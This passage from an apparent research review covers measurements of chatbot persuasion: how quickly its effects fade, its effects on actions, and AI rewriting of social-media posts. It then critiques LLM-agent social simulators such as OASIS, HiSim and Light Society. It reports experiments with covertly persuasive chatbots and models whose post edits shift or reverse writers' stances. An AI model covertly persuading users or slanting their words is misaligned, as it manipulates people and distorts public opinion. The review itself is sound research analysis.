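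The 60% also depends on how the experiment was set up. Velez and colleagues paid people for having at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economics. Other topics would have given the chatbot fewer opportunities: economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The 2026 midterm elections came up in about 0.7%, even though the experiment ran during the campaign. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. The field data support this, at least for elections.

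A company could instruct its chatbot to be pushier, but the experiment suggests that this would put users off. The covert group was 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the eight weeks, but they were being paid. A simulation that makes its chatbot more forceful should probably also let users leave, which would make exposure and effect size depend on each other.

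The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive. On the other hand, they expect covert persuasion to do even worse on a polarized issue than on basic income. The experiment tested one cautious strategy on one easy topic, so modellers have to extrapolate to simulate another strategy.

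### How fast the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten). Among the 2,782 people who answered again about policy issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

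Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment with a shorter follow-up. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and the difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later.

The usual way to put such results into a simulation is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of its size in every period. If $E_0$ is the initial effect and $h$ the half-life, the effect after time $t$ is

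$$E(t) = E_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{t \,\ln 2}{\ln\bigl(E_0/E(t)\bigr)}$$

For the policy conversations, using the median of ten months, this gives

$$h = \frac{10 \times 0.693}{\ln(12.9/1.9)} \approx 3.6\ \text{months}$$

and for the social media conversations

$$h = \frac{3 \times 0.693}{\ln(0.168/0.101)} \approx 4.1\ \text{weeks}$$

Both numbers are uncertain. The interval around the 1.9 points allows a half-life from 2.0 to 5.1 months. The three-week drop in the social media experiment was barely distinguishable from no drop, so the effect could have had a half-life as short as about a week, or might not have been fading.

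Still, the two estimates differ almost fourfold, and a modeller can't just choose the more convenient one. With a half-life of 4.1 weeks, the effect of the policy conversations would have fallen below 0.01 points after ten months, but 1.9 points remained. The experiments differed in topic, conversation length and method of measurement, which may fully explain the gap. But early follow-ups would also give a short half-life and late ones a long half-life if persuasion fades quickly at first and then levels off at a small, lasting effect.

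Two time points aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Steady decay has one unknown, the half-life, which can be calculated from one follow-up. A fast drop to a lasting remainder has two unknowns, the speed of the drop and the size of the remainder, so many combinations fit the same follow-up. A remainder of 1.9 points with a half-life of two weeks for the rest would produce the ten-month result, and so would a remainder of 1 point with a half-life of 2.7 months. The table compares the first combination with steady decay.

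| Time since conversation | Steady decay, half-life 3.6 months | Fast drop to a lasting 1.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 month | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 months | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 months | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 0.1 | 1.9 |

For a simulation, the path between the two measurements matters as much as the end. Over the first ten months, the average effect is 5.7 points with steady decay and 2.6 points with the fast drop. Because people talk to one another during those months, a simulated public would pass on more than twice as much of the chatbot's influence with steady decay. After two years, more influence remains with the fast drop, because what is left after the drop is permanent, while steady decay has removed almost all of it. Simulating a campaign that ends a week before an election would require a different part of this curve than simulating one that lasts a decade.

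More time points help only if the measurements are precise. Velez and colleagues repeated the social media questions several times. Standardized slightly differently, the effect was 0.173 SD at first, 0.101 after three weeks, 0.062, 0.067, 0.083 and 0.060 in the fifth to eighth weeks, and 0.027 after about nine weeks. The figures for weeks five to eight look like a plateau, but the last one is lower. Each has a standard error of about 0.04, so the data are compatible with both steady decay and a lasting remainder of about 0.06 SD. A larger initial effect would make it easier to tell which is right. In the table, the two curves are more than six points apart after one month, a gap that a follow-up as large as the September one could easily detect.

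Older studies of political messages mostly suggest that effects fade quickly at first. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* found that effects in 18 survey experiments were about half their original size after ten days. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) found that most of the effect of election advertising decayed quickly, but that some of the effect of presidential advertising lasted at least six weeks. This looks more like a quick drop to a smaller, persistent effect than like steady decay.

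Some chatbot studies report no fading. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), conversations that encouraged people to recognize the limits of their knowledge had the same effect after 14 days as immediately afterwards. But with 400 participants, the margin of error was wide enough that the effect could have shrunk by almost half, which would mean a half-life of little more than two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found an effect after about two weeks, but in only 47 people. Neither study justifies leaving decay out of a simulation. Nobody knows how long the 0.36 SD effect of the overt conversation about basic income lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second follow-up when the covert effect turned out to be so small.

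### Repeated exposure

Decay would matter less if a chatbot could keep renewing its influence. The simplest assumption is that every exposure adds the same amount $e$, which then fades with half-life $h$. Someone exposed at regular intervals of length $\tau$ would build up to a total effect of

$$\frac{e}{1 - 2^{-\tau/h}}$$

With one conversation a week, that total is 2.6 times the effect of a single conversation if the half-life is ten days, 6.4 times if it is 4.1 weeks, and 23 times if it is 3.6 months. Under this rule, the choice of half-life can therefore change the result by a factor of nine. The rule also can't be right for large effects. With the 3.6-month half-life, weekly conversations worth 12.9 points each would eventually move a person by about 300 points on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must add less than earlier ones, but none of the experiments here measures how much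 less.

The field experiment offers weak evidence about repetition. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third didn't shift more. This fits the idea that repetition adds nothing. But if every conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment also had trouble detecting growth in the effect over time. None of the seven weekly surveys showed a clear effect, and there was no visible upward trend.

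Repeating a message can backfire with some people. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people who viewed scientific authority favorably found the messages easier to follow and became more likely to support climate measures, while people who distrusted it found the messages more tiring and became less likely to support the measures. A simulation with one repetition parameter for everyone would average these reactions and miss the polarization.

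A chatbot may become more persuasive as people get to know it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who used a chatbot over several sessions, participants felt closer to it and rated it as more competent over time, whether or not the researchers had personalized it. They also told it more about themselves. But people can like a chatbot without agreeing with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions. For now, a modeller has to run the simulation with several different rules for how repeated conversations affect persuasion and report how much the results change.

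### Attitudes, actions and passing a view on

The effect sizes so far measure changes in attitude, but models of sharing need changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first can stand in for the second, using two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

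Conversations of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model mix all the strategies, raised signing by 23.7 points.

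These correlations aren't conclusive. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to explain. A more informative result is that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is plausible because facts may persuade sceptics, while supporters need prompting to act.

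A modeller therefore shouldn't convert an attitude effect into extra sharing at a fixed rate. A model of opinions, such as the averaging models in the previous section, needs the attitude effect, applied mostly to agents who disagree or are undecided, while a model of sharing needs an effect on behaviour, applied mostly to agents who already agree. A chatbot that only motivated existing supporters could raise a message's reproduction number without changing anyone's mind, and a simulation based on attitude experiments would show no effect.

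None of these experiments measured how often participants convinced a friend, which is a further step than signing a petition on the next screen. The field experiment could not easily have measured this. Velez and colleagues invited almost five million voters and 3,160 took part, so few participants probably knew one another, and any friends they persuaded were outside the data.

The missing number, how many others each persuaded person brings along, can easily affect a model's result more than the measured ones do. Suppose a covert campaign directly changes one vote in a hundred, as in the basic income experiment. By the cascade formula in the previous section, the total is 1.1 votes in a hundred if each person who changes sides brings along an average of 0.1 others, and up to 10 if the average is 0.9. Researchers could estimate this average by randomly assigning people to a persuasive chatbot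 and then surveying their friends, who never used it. Without such a study, a modeller can make the campaign look harmless or decisive by choosing a different value.

### AI-edited posts on real networks

AI can also affect public opinion by rewriting what people say to one another. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it has since withdrawn. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the bias of such editing and used the measurements in a simulation, alongside parameters they had to assume.

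The experiment started with tweets that people had written for or against six subjects, including abortion, feminism and atheism. Nine language models rewrote the tweets, with instructions to improve them while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. A set of five automatic classifiers then scored each original and rewritten tweet from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias on a subject was the rewritten score minus the original score, averaged over equal numbers of tweets from each side. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, made tweets more favourable on every subject except atheism, where it made them more religious.

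Some rewrites reversed the original's position. One model turned a sarcastic tweet tagged #climatechangehoax into an earnest one tagged #ClimateAction. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these rewrites out of their main estimate because users would be unlikely to post them.

The scores are an imperfect measure of opinion because they reflect the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, and that confidence depends partly on how clearly the text is written, even when the message is the same. Balancing the two sides should cancel much of this effect in the average bias. But no human readers judged whether the edited tweets seemed more extreme, and the researchers suggest involving people in future work.

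The next step was a model of how the edited posts affect readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people average the opinions around them but remain attached to their starting opinion, and inserted the AI between writer and reader:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\, x_i(0) + (1-s_i) \sum_j w_{ij}\, f\bigl(x_j(t)\bigr)$$

Here $s_i$ is the stubbornness of person $i$, equal to one minus the openness $\lambda_i$ from the previous section, and $w_{ij}$ is again how much $i$ listens to $j$. The new function $f$ maps the opinion $j$ holds to the opinion expressed in $j$'s post after the AI edits it. If the AI changed nothing, $f(x)$ would equal $x$ and this would be the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model.

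A simple version of $f$ shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose the AI keeps a share $m$ of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with a position $\nu$ of its own, so that $f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$. Applied once to everyone's starting opinion, this shifts the average by some amount $B$, the one-off bias. But readers partly adopt the shifted opinions, write new posts that reflect them, and have those edited too. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the average opinion eventually shifts by

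$$B \cdot \frac{1-s}{1 - m(1-s)}$$

This is the same kind of sum as the expected size of a cascade, with $m(1-s)$ in place of R. If a population has an average opinion of 0.45 and an AI moves each opinion 10% of the way towards 1 ($m = 0.9$), the one-off bias is 0.055. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the long-run shift is about 0.10, enough to move the average from slightly against to slightly in favour. With a stubbornness of 0.1 it is 0.26, and with 0.6 it is only 0.034, less than the one-off bias. For any $m$, the long-run shift cannot exceed the one-off bias once stubbornness reaches 0.5.

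The researchers then ran the model on real networks. The largest network in their main results was a part of Twitter with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the simple $f$ with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. A random share of users, 60% in most of the reported comparisons, had the AI edit everything they posted, and the rest never used it. After 100 steps, average opinion on abortion had moved in the direction of the AI's bias in every population they tried. The largest shift across many settings was 8.9 times the one-off bias, but the change in opinion could still be small if that bias was very small.

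Tsirtsis and colleagues used a real network but made up most of its users' characteristics. They drew each user's stubbornness at random around an average they chose, which was 0.3 in several of the main runs. They also assigned starting opinions at random, clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, so like-minded users weren't more likely to follow one another, although they often are on real platforms. Users who had the AI edit their posts accepted every edit, and readers took the edited post as the writer's true opinion. The model's steps have no set length in days or weeks, so a modeller would have to decide how much time a step represents before using a measured half-life.

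Among these assumptions, stubbornness matters most, because it determines whether the network amplifies or dampens the bias. Experiments with people support the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but they don't provide the right stubbornness value for Twitter users reading about abortion. The share of accepted edits would be much easier to measure, and a platform with an editing tool probably already has it in its logs. The measured part of the model may also become outdated quickly. By the classifiers' scores, Gemma turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into tweets in favour, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna did this to 19%, so a simulation based on the newer model might well start from a smaller bias.

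## How populations of language-model agents are built and run

With language-model agents, the researcher no longer has to supply a number for every reaction to a message. The researcher still decides who the agents are, whom they follow, how often they come online and which posts they see. These choices can affect the result as much as the language model does.

### One time step in OASIS

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can simulate X or Reddit with up to a million agents. An agent might, for example, play a nurse who mostly posts in the evening. The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and each time step represents three minutes.

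The program first decides whether the nurse is online. Every agent has a list of 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day. For agents that represent real users, the probability for user $i$ in hour $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\max_k f_{kj}}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is how often the user was active in that hour, and the denominator is the figure for the busiest user in the group. If the nurse posted twice between 8 and 9 p.m. in the sampled days and the busiest user posted 20 times, the nurse has a 10% chance of coming online at each step, which means about twice in the hour. The busiest user comes online at all 20 steps. The formula preserves who is more active than whom, but not how often anyone really opens the app.

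If the nurse is online, the recommender fills the feed. In the X version, it ranks posts from accounts the nurse follows by number of likes, then adds posts from strangers. A stranger's post scores higher if it is recent, if its text resembles the nurse's profile and recent posts, and if its author has many followers. An author with a million followers gets twice the weight of one with fewer than a thousand.

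The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score", which follows a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

$$h = \log_{10}\bigl(\max(|u-d|,\,1)\bigr) + \operatorname{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

Here $u$ and $d$ are the post's upvotes and downvotes, $t$ is the time of submission in seconds, and $t_0$ is a fixed moment in December 2005. The first term counts votes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 net upvotes to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 1 to 10. The second term favours new posts. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 10 net upvotes ties with one that has 100 but is 12.5 hours older.

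The sign in the second term is +1 if upvotes outnumber downvotes, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if equal. For a post from 2024, the time term is about 13,000, so the sign outweighs any realistic number of votes. A single downvote on a new post sends it to the bottom of the ranking.

The program then writes a prompt for the language model. The prompt contains the nurse's persona, the posts in the feed, and a memory of earlier posts and how the nurse responded to them and why. It also lists the available actions. There are 21 in total, including posting, commenting, reposting, liking, disliking, following, muting, searching and doing nothing, but most experiments offer fewer. The model has to reply with a reason and one or more actions, in a format the program can read.

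One line of the prompt describes the option of doing nothing: "most of the time, you just don't feel like" reposting or liking. It serves the same purpose as the sharing probability in a cascade model. The line presumably makes agents share less, but unlike a probability, it doesn't specify how much less.

Finally, the program carries out the chosen action and updates its database. If the nurse reposts a story, the repost goes into the nurse's history and can appear in followers' feeds at the next step. If the nurse follows someone new, the program adds that link to the network.

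### What a million agents cost

Yang and colleagues reported how long one step took on A100 processors, Nvidia chips for running AI models. The last column shows the hours multiplied by the number of processors.

| Agents | A100 processors | Hours per step | Processor-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 18 | 486 |

Simulating three minutes with a million agents took 18 hours. At that rate, simulating a day would take almost a year, and simulating the eight-week field experiment on basic income would take about 55 years. Processor time also grows faster than the population, and ten times as many agents needed more than 30 times as much. One likely reason is that the recommender has to match more agents with more posts.

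The agents were also far busier than real users. In each step, the million agents wrote 48,500 posts and 97,100 comments, a rate of about 70 items per agent per simulated day. Another version of the paper describes a quieter run, in which ordinary agents had only a 1% chance of coming online at each step. That run completed 60 steps, or three simulated hours, within a week on 24 processors. These are 2024 figures and newer chips are faster, but simulating a months-long influence campaign this way would need a very large speed-up.

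### Calling the language model less often

Simulations can save money by using the language model only for the most prominent users. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) did this in HiSim, the simulator described in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*. They took 1,000 real Twitter users from each of six episodes in the #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and abortion debates. In each episode, 300 influential or very active users became language-model agents running on GPT-3.5. Each of the other 700 was represented by a number between −1 and 1, which changed according to a rule such as bounded confidence. When a language-model agent posted, software converted the text into a number so that the other 700 could react to it.

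Ordinary users in HiSim, who make up 70% of the population, receive only an argument's score, so a brilliant chatbot message and a clumsy one with the same score would affect them equally. Influence also runs only from core users to ordinary ones. Mou and colleagues left out influence in the opposite direction because they considered it slight, but without it, the model can't simulate a rumour that starts among ordinary users and spreads until a celebrity picks it up.

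Mou and colleagues tested five rules for ordinary users on three movements. In all 15 combinations, the trend in average attitude followed the real one more closely when a language model ran the core users than when the same rule governed everybody. But in eight of the 15, the average attitude was further from the real level. The language model tended to write clearly supportive posts, so the simulation overstated support.

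Another solution is to ask the language model about types of people. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) added this method to the AgentTorch framework and simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave GPT-3.5 each combination of characteristics, such as age, gender and income, along with current case numbers and stimulus payments, and asked three times whether such a person would go to work. If two of the three answers were yes, everyone of that type had a two-in-three chance of working, and the program drew each person's decision at random. Each week's decisions for the whole city took only about 400 queries. Baumann and Starnini similarly replaced their agents with a table of sharing probabilities.

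Chopra and colleagues compared three ways to forecast infections and unemployment in a city. With 300 language-model queries per step, they could either simulate the whole city by agent type or simulate 300 individual agents and scale up the results. The third method simulated the whole city with fixed rules and no language model. For infections, the mean squared error was 95 with types, 2,915 with fixed rules and 4,312 with individual agents. The order was the same for unemployment. The individual agents probably did worst because 300 people are too few to reproduce an epidemic in a city. Some of the advantage of types over rules may come from data leakage, since GPT-3.5's training text could have included information about the pandemic. Chopra and colleagues list such leakage as an unsolved problem.

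Simulating types leaves out personal history. Two women of the same age and income get the same probabilities, even if one has argued with a chatbot every evening for a month. A modeller could make that history part of the type, but the number of types would quickly become unmanageable. Recording which of ten posts a person has seen would multiply that number by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with a small neural network that imitates it. Its system, Light Society, simulates encounters between an influencer and a listener, each of whom agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral about a statement. For each statement, Gemini 2.0 Flash first determined the outcomes of about 400,000 encounters from the two people's profiles and opinions, and the small network was trained to predict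 these outcomes. The researchers then stored its predictions for every pairing of 10,000 profiles and every combination of opinions in a table of 900 million entries. During the simulation, the program only had to look up each encounter in this table, which made it possible to run a billion agents for 100 rounds.

No agent read or wrote anything in Light Society's full-scale run, so the run was effectively a rule-based model whose rule came from Gemini. Testing a more persuasive chatbot would require collecting new encounters and training a new network.

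The network also imitates Gemini imperfectly. For the statement that AI automation will lead to mass unemployment, the share of encounters that changed the listener's opinion differed from Gemini's by 8.6 percentage points. Four other imitation methods did worse, with errors of up to 19.4 points. But when Guan and colleagues ran a population of 10,000 with the network handling none, some or all of the encounters, opinion followed roughly the same course each time.

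### Real and invented populations

Simulators also differ in how much of the population comes from data. *S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) used real accounts, posts and follow links from social media debates about gender discrimination and nuclear energy, with up to 17,945 users. The researchers didn't know the users' age, gender or occupation, so a language model guessed them. On test data, it got gender right 71% of the time and missed age by an average of 7.5 years.

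Gao and colleagues also ran the independent cascade and linear threshold models on the same data. Their language-model agents predicted the spread of information about gender discrimination better than both models, but did worse than both on nuclear energy.

*Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented population. Each persona has an age, an education level, a political leaning, interests and five personality traits, each set to high or low. The agents can comment on real news stories, which the program collects from a choice of more than 600 feeds, and a researcher can compare recommenders by giving different ones to different agents. To choose an agent's next action, the program prompts the language model to pick a word "randomly" from a list. How often agents post, read or comment therefore depends on the model's biases in picking words, not on how people divide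 their time.

Some systems, such as *AgentSociety*, simulate more than a social media platform. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes AgentSociety's agents as having psychological states that motivate them within a realistic social environment. HiSim's division of labour remains popular among newer systems. *GASim* (2026) also combines language-model agents with rules, and a case study in *SocioVerse2* (2026) again has 300 language-model core users in a population of 1,000.

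The table shows where the main inputs of six systems come from. In all six systems, a language model or a rule supplies the agents' reactions.

| System | Real data | Invented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS (million-agent runs) | Profiles of 196 users with large followings; statistics on age and personality | All other personas and their follow links |
| HiSim | Users, past tweets and follow links | Political leanings and attitude scores, inferred from tweets |
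| AgentTorch | Census data, case numbers, unemployment and mobility | Willingness to work or stay at home |
| Light Society | 10,000 profiles from an international survey | Contact network and starting opinions |
| S³ | Users, posts and follow links | Age, gender and occupation, inferred from text |
| Y Social | News stories | The whole population |

The invented inputs matter most in OASIS's largest runs. Yang and colleagues drew each agent's age, personality type and profession independently, then had a language model write a life story to match. Independent draws can produce implausible agents, such as a teenage surgeon. More seriously, they remove the links between age, work and outlook that help determine who believes what.

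The follow links are just as artificial. Each new agent gets two topics of interest and has a fixed chance of following a core user who covers them. (The paper gives the chance as 0.2 in one place and 0.1 in another.) This procedure doesn't create groups of ordinary users who follow one another. A complex contagion, such as a rumour that requires several sources, needs these groups to spread, so it could fail in this population just because of how the researchers drew the network.

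### Polarization and herding in OASIS

Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real rumours and also tested whether their agents show two familiar patterns of group behaviour. The first was polarization, the tendency of people with similar views to become more extreme as they talk. The 196 core agents were prompted to be cautious from the start. They discussed whether Helen, a successful writer of westerns, should risk her time on a more ambitious novel. Every ten steps, the agents answered a questionnaire about what she should do, and another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared their answers with their first ones.

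Over 80 steps, the agents' advice became increasingly cautious, especially when they ran on a version of Llama without safety guardrails. But GPT-4o mini judged which of two answers was "more extreme", with instructions to call it a draw if their tone didn't clearly differ. The version without guardrails often used phrases such as "always better", which sound more extreme even when the advice is the same. The comparison with the agents' first answers also doesn't show that discussion caused the change, because agents might drift towards blunter answers just by repeating themselves. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't meet Larooij and Törnberg's minimum standard for validation.

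The herding experiment did have a human comparison, a 2013 study in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave comments on a website a first vote and observed how other users voted afterwards. Yang and colleagues repeated it with 3,600 agents and 116,932 real Reddit comments. Some comments started with a like, some with a dislike and some with neither.

The agents' final scores were close to the human ones when a comment started with a like, but much lower when it started with a dislike. People tended to correct the dislike by voting the comment up, while agents tended to add dislikes of their own or give fewer likes. A simulation with these agents would probably exaggerate how much damage a few bots could do by voting down accurate posts, and how easily users could vote down a false one.

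Yang and colleagues then had agents comment on false statements, such as the claim that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. The first vote on a statement made no visible difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000, statements that started with a dislike attracted comments that disagreed more strongly, as scored by GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that herding gets stronger as the number of agents increases.

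### Why more agents are not more evidence

A simpler explanation is that the herding may have been there all along but was too weak to detect with 100 agents. At every population size, a tenth of the agents came online at each step, and each read five posts from a list. The list had 50 posts for 100 agents and 5,000 posts for 10,000 agents, so a listed post always had an average of one reader per step. But the larger population produced about 1,400 comments per step instead of 14, which makes the margin of error roughly ten times smaller.

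Yang and colleagues also reported that larger populations give more helpful opinions, and argued that size is crucial for simulating groups accurately. They asked the same 196 core agents for advice in populations of different sizes, and a language model judged which advice was better. Going from 196 agents to 10,196 improved the advice in 76.5% of cases. Going on to 100,196 improved it in 107 cases and made it worse in 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge's criteria included politeness, professionalism and reference to reliable sources, which are qualities of a good AI assistant but could make simulated social media users less realistic.

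The problem is clearest in their largest experiment, in which a core user posted four true news stories and four false variants to a million agents, which wrote 733,824 posts. For all four stories, more posts resembled the false version than the true one. With only four stories, there would be a one-in-16 chance of this result even if the true and false versions were equally likely to attract more similar posts. All four false versions also ended in hashtags, while none of the true ones did, so the agents may have responded to the hashtags rather than the falsehood. Rewriting the stories might show which it was, but adding another million agents would not.

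Adding agents to a simulation reduces random variation, but it doesn't show how the results depend on the language and model used, because all the agents share them. Across five runs of Light Society, each with a billion agents and differing only in which influencers spoke when, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of its average. But when Guan and colleagues had Gemini simulate conversations about whether short videos reduce attention spans, listeners changed their opinion 30% of the time in Chinese and 25% in French. The choice of language model also affected how much agents trusted one another in an economic game.

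Guan and colleagues advise treating their results as hypotheses to test, "not as evidence about real societies on their own". A researcher with a fixed computing budget would usually learn more from a thousand agents, many different stories and several language models than from a million agents and four stories.

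## Simulated individuals compared with matched people

Agents that run on the same language model share its errors, so researchers have to look for those errors in the individual agent. The most direct way is to give the same message to a person and to a language model playing that person, then compare their answers. Suppose Anna, a 52-year-old nurse, reads three posts about basic income and rates her support for it. The researcher gives the model the same posts and a description of Anna, and prompts it for the rating she would give. A few hundred such pairs show whether the agents are right on average, whether they are right about each person, and whether their answers vary as much as people's do.

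An agent population can pass one of these checks and fail the others. In the made-up example below, five people rate a policy from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and two simulations are meant to reproduce their ratings.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.4 | |
| Simulation A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
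| Simulation B | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Both simulations get the average right. Simulation A loses all the variation between people, while simulation B keeps the right amount but swaps supporters and opponents. An opinion poll could not reveal B's mistake, because the totals match. The mistake would matter in a simulated network, where a message's effect depends on who holds which views and who follows them.

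### Belief changes in 391 people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, made this kind of comparison for the step that most opinion simulations repeat, in which an agent reads other people's messages and revises its view. They analysed answers from 391 people in the UK about basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

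Six language models then simulated each participant. The models received the same comments, along with the person's starting rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores. This produced 1,173 pairs of final ratings for each model.

| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
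| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a clear directional bias after the researchers corrected for testing six models. GPT-5 Mini resembles simulation B because it had the smallest average difference but the second-largest error per person. Some errors cancelled out across topics and sets of comments, so a model that shows no clear bias overall could still be biased on the topic a modeller wants to simulate.

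The comparison lacks a baseline, such as a prediction that everyone keeps their starting rating. That baseline's error would equal the average size of people's rating changes, and many people didn't change their rating. Without it, an error of 0.64 points doesn't show that Gemini predicted anything about persuasion, because Gemini was given each person's starting rating.

The models also mostly gave too many neutral ratings and too few extreme ones. Their agents changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. The agents' rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they played. Agents with different personas tended to find the same comments convincing, while people disagreed about which were convincing.

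A simulation that produces too many small opinion changes can misestimate persuasion even when its average shift is right. Suppose a message moves 10 of 100 people by two points, but the simulation moves 20 of them by one point. The average shift is 0.2 points in both cases. If everyone starts out neutral, the message wins 10 supporters in reality and 20 in the simulation. If everyone starts out mildly opposed, it still wins 10 supporters in reality but none in the simulation, where 20 opponents only become neutral. Such a simulation would exaggerate a chatbot's influence on undecided people and understate its ability to convert opponents.

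Wording also affected some models much more than it affected people. Half the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and the other half saw its opposite. After reading the comments, people's support fell by 0.43 points with the first wording and 0.36 with the second. In Gemini's simulations, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05. A modeller who tested Gemini with only one wording could conclude that the comments had a large effect or almost none, depending on the wording chosen.

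### Starting opinions and errors over many rounds

Pohl and colleagues also had the models predict each person's starting rating from the rest of the description. None of the six models reproduced the real distribution of opinions. When the agents then read the comments and updated these predicted opinions, all six models had a clear directional bias.

By contrast, leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference in the three models the researchers tested this on, as long as they kept the real starting opinions. In the human data, these characteristics were also weak predictors of who changed their mind. This calls into question the effort researchers put into specifying ages and personality types for many of the simulators in the previous section. Light Society, for example, used real survey profiles but artificial starting opinions.

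When a simulation starts from real opinions, only the first round uses them. In the second round, the agents start from the model's slightly wrong answers, and the third round builds on the errors of the second. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift" and worry that it could move the agents away from realistic opinions, the only starting points from which the models did reasonably well.

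If every round moved all agents 5% closer to neutral, the spread of opinion would halve in 14 rounds. After 100 rounds, the number in Light Society's full-scale run, less than 1% of it would remain. Random errors would matter less because they partly cancel out. Over 100 rounds, independent errors add up to about ten times the error of one round, while a constant bias adds up to 100 times its size in one round, unless something pulls the agents back.

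Drift towards neutral would make polarization appear to decline by itself. It would also make a simulated campaign look less effective if it tries to turn neutral people into supporters, and more effective if it only tries to soften opponents. But the experiment had one round, so it doesn't show how quickly drift happens, or whether it happens at all. The test with invented starting opinions is only indirect evidence, because those opinions were badly wrong from the start. Researchers could measure drift by having groups of people discuss a topic over several rounds, and having simulated copies of the same groups do so separately.

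### Interviews, surveys and digital twins

If age and personality are not enough to simulate someone, a much fuller description might be. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, making it one of the few tests of a model released since mid-2026.

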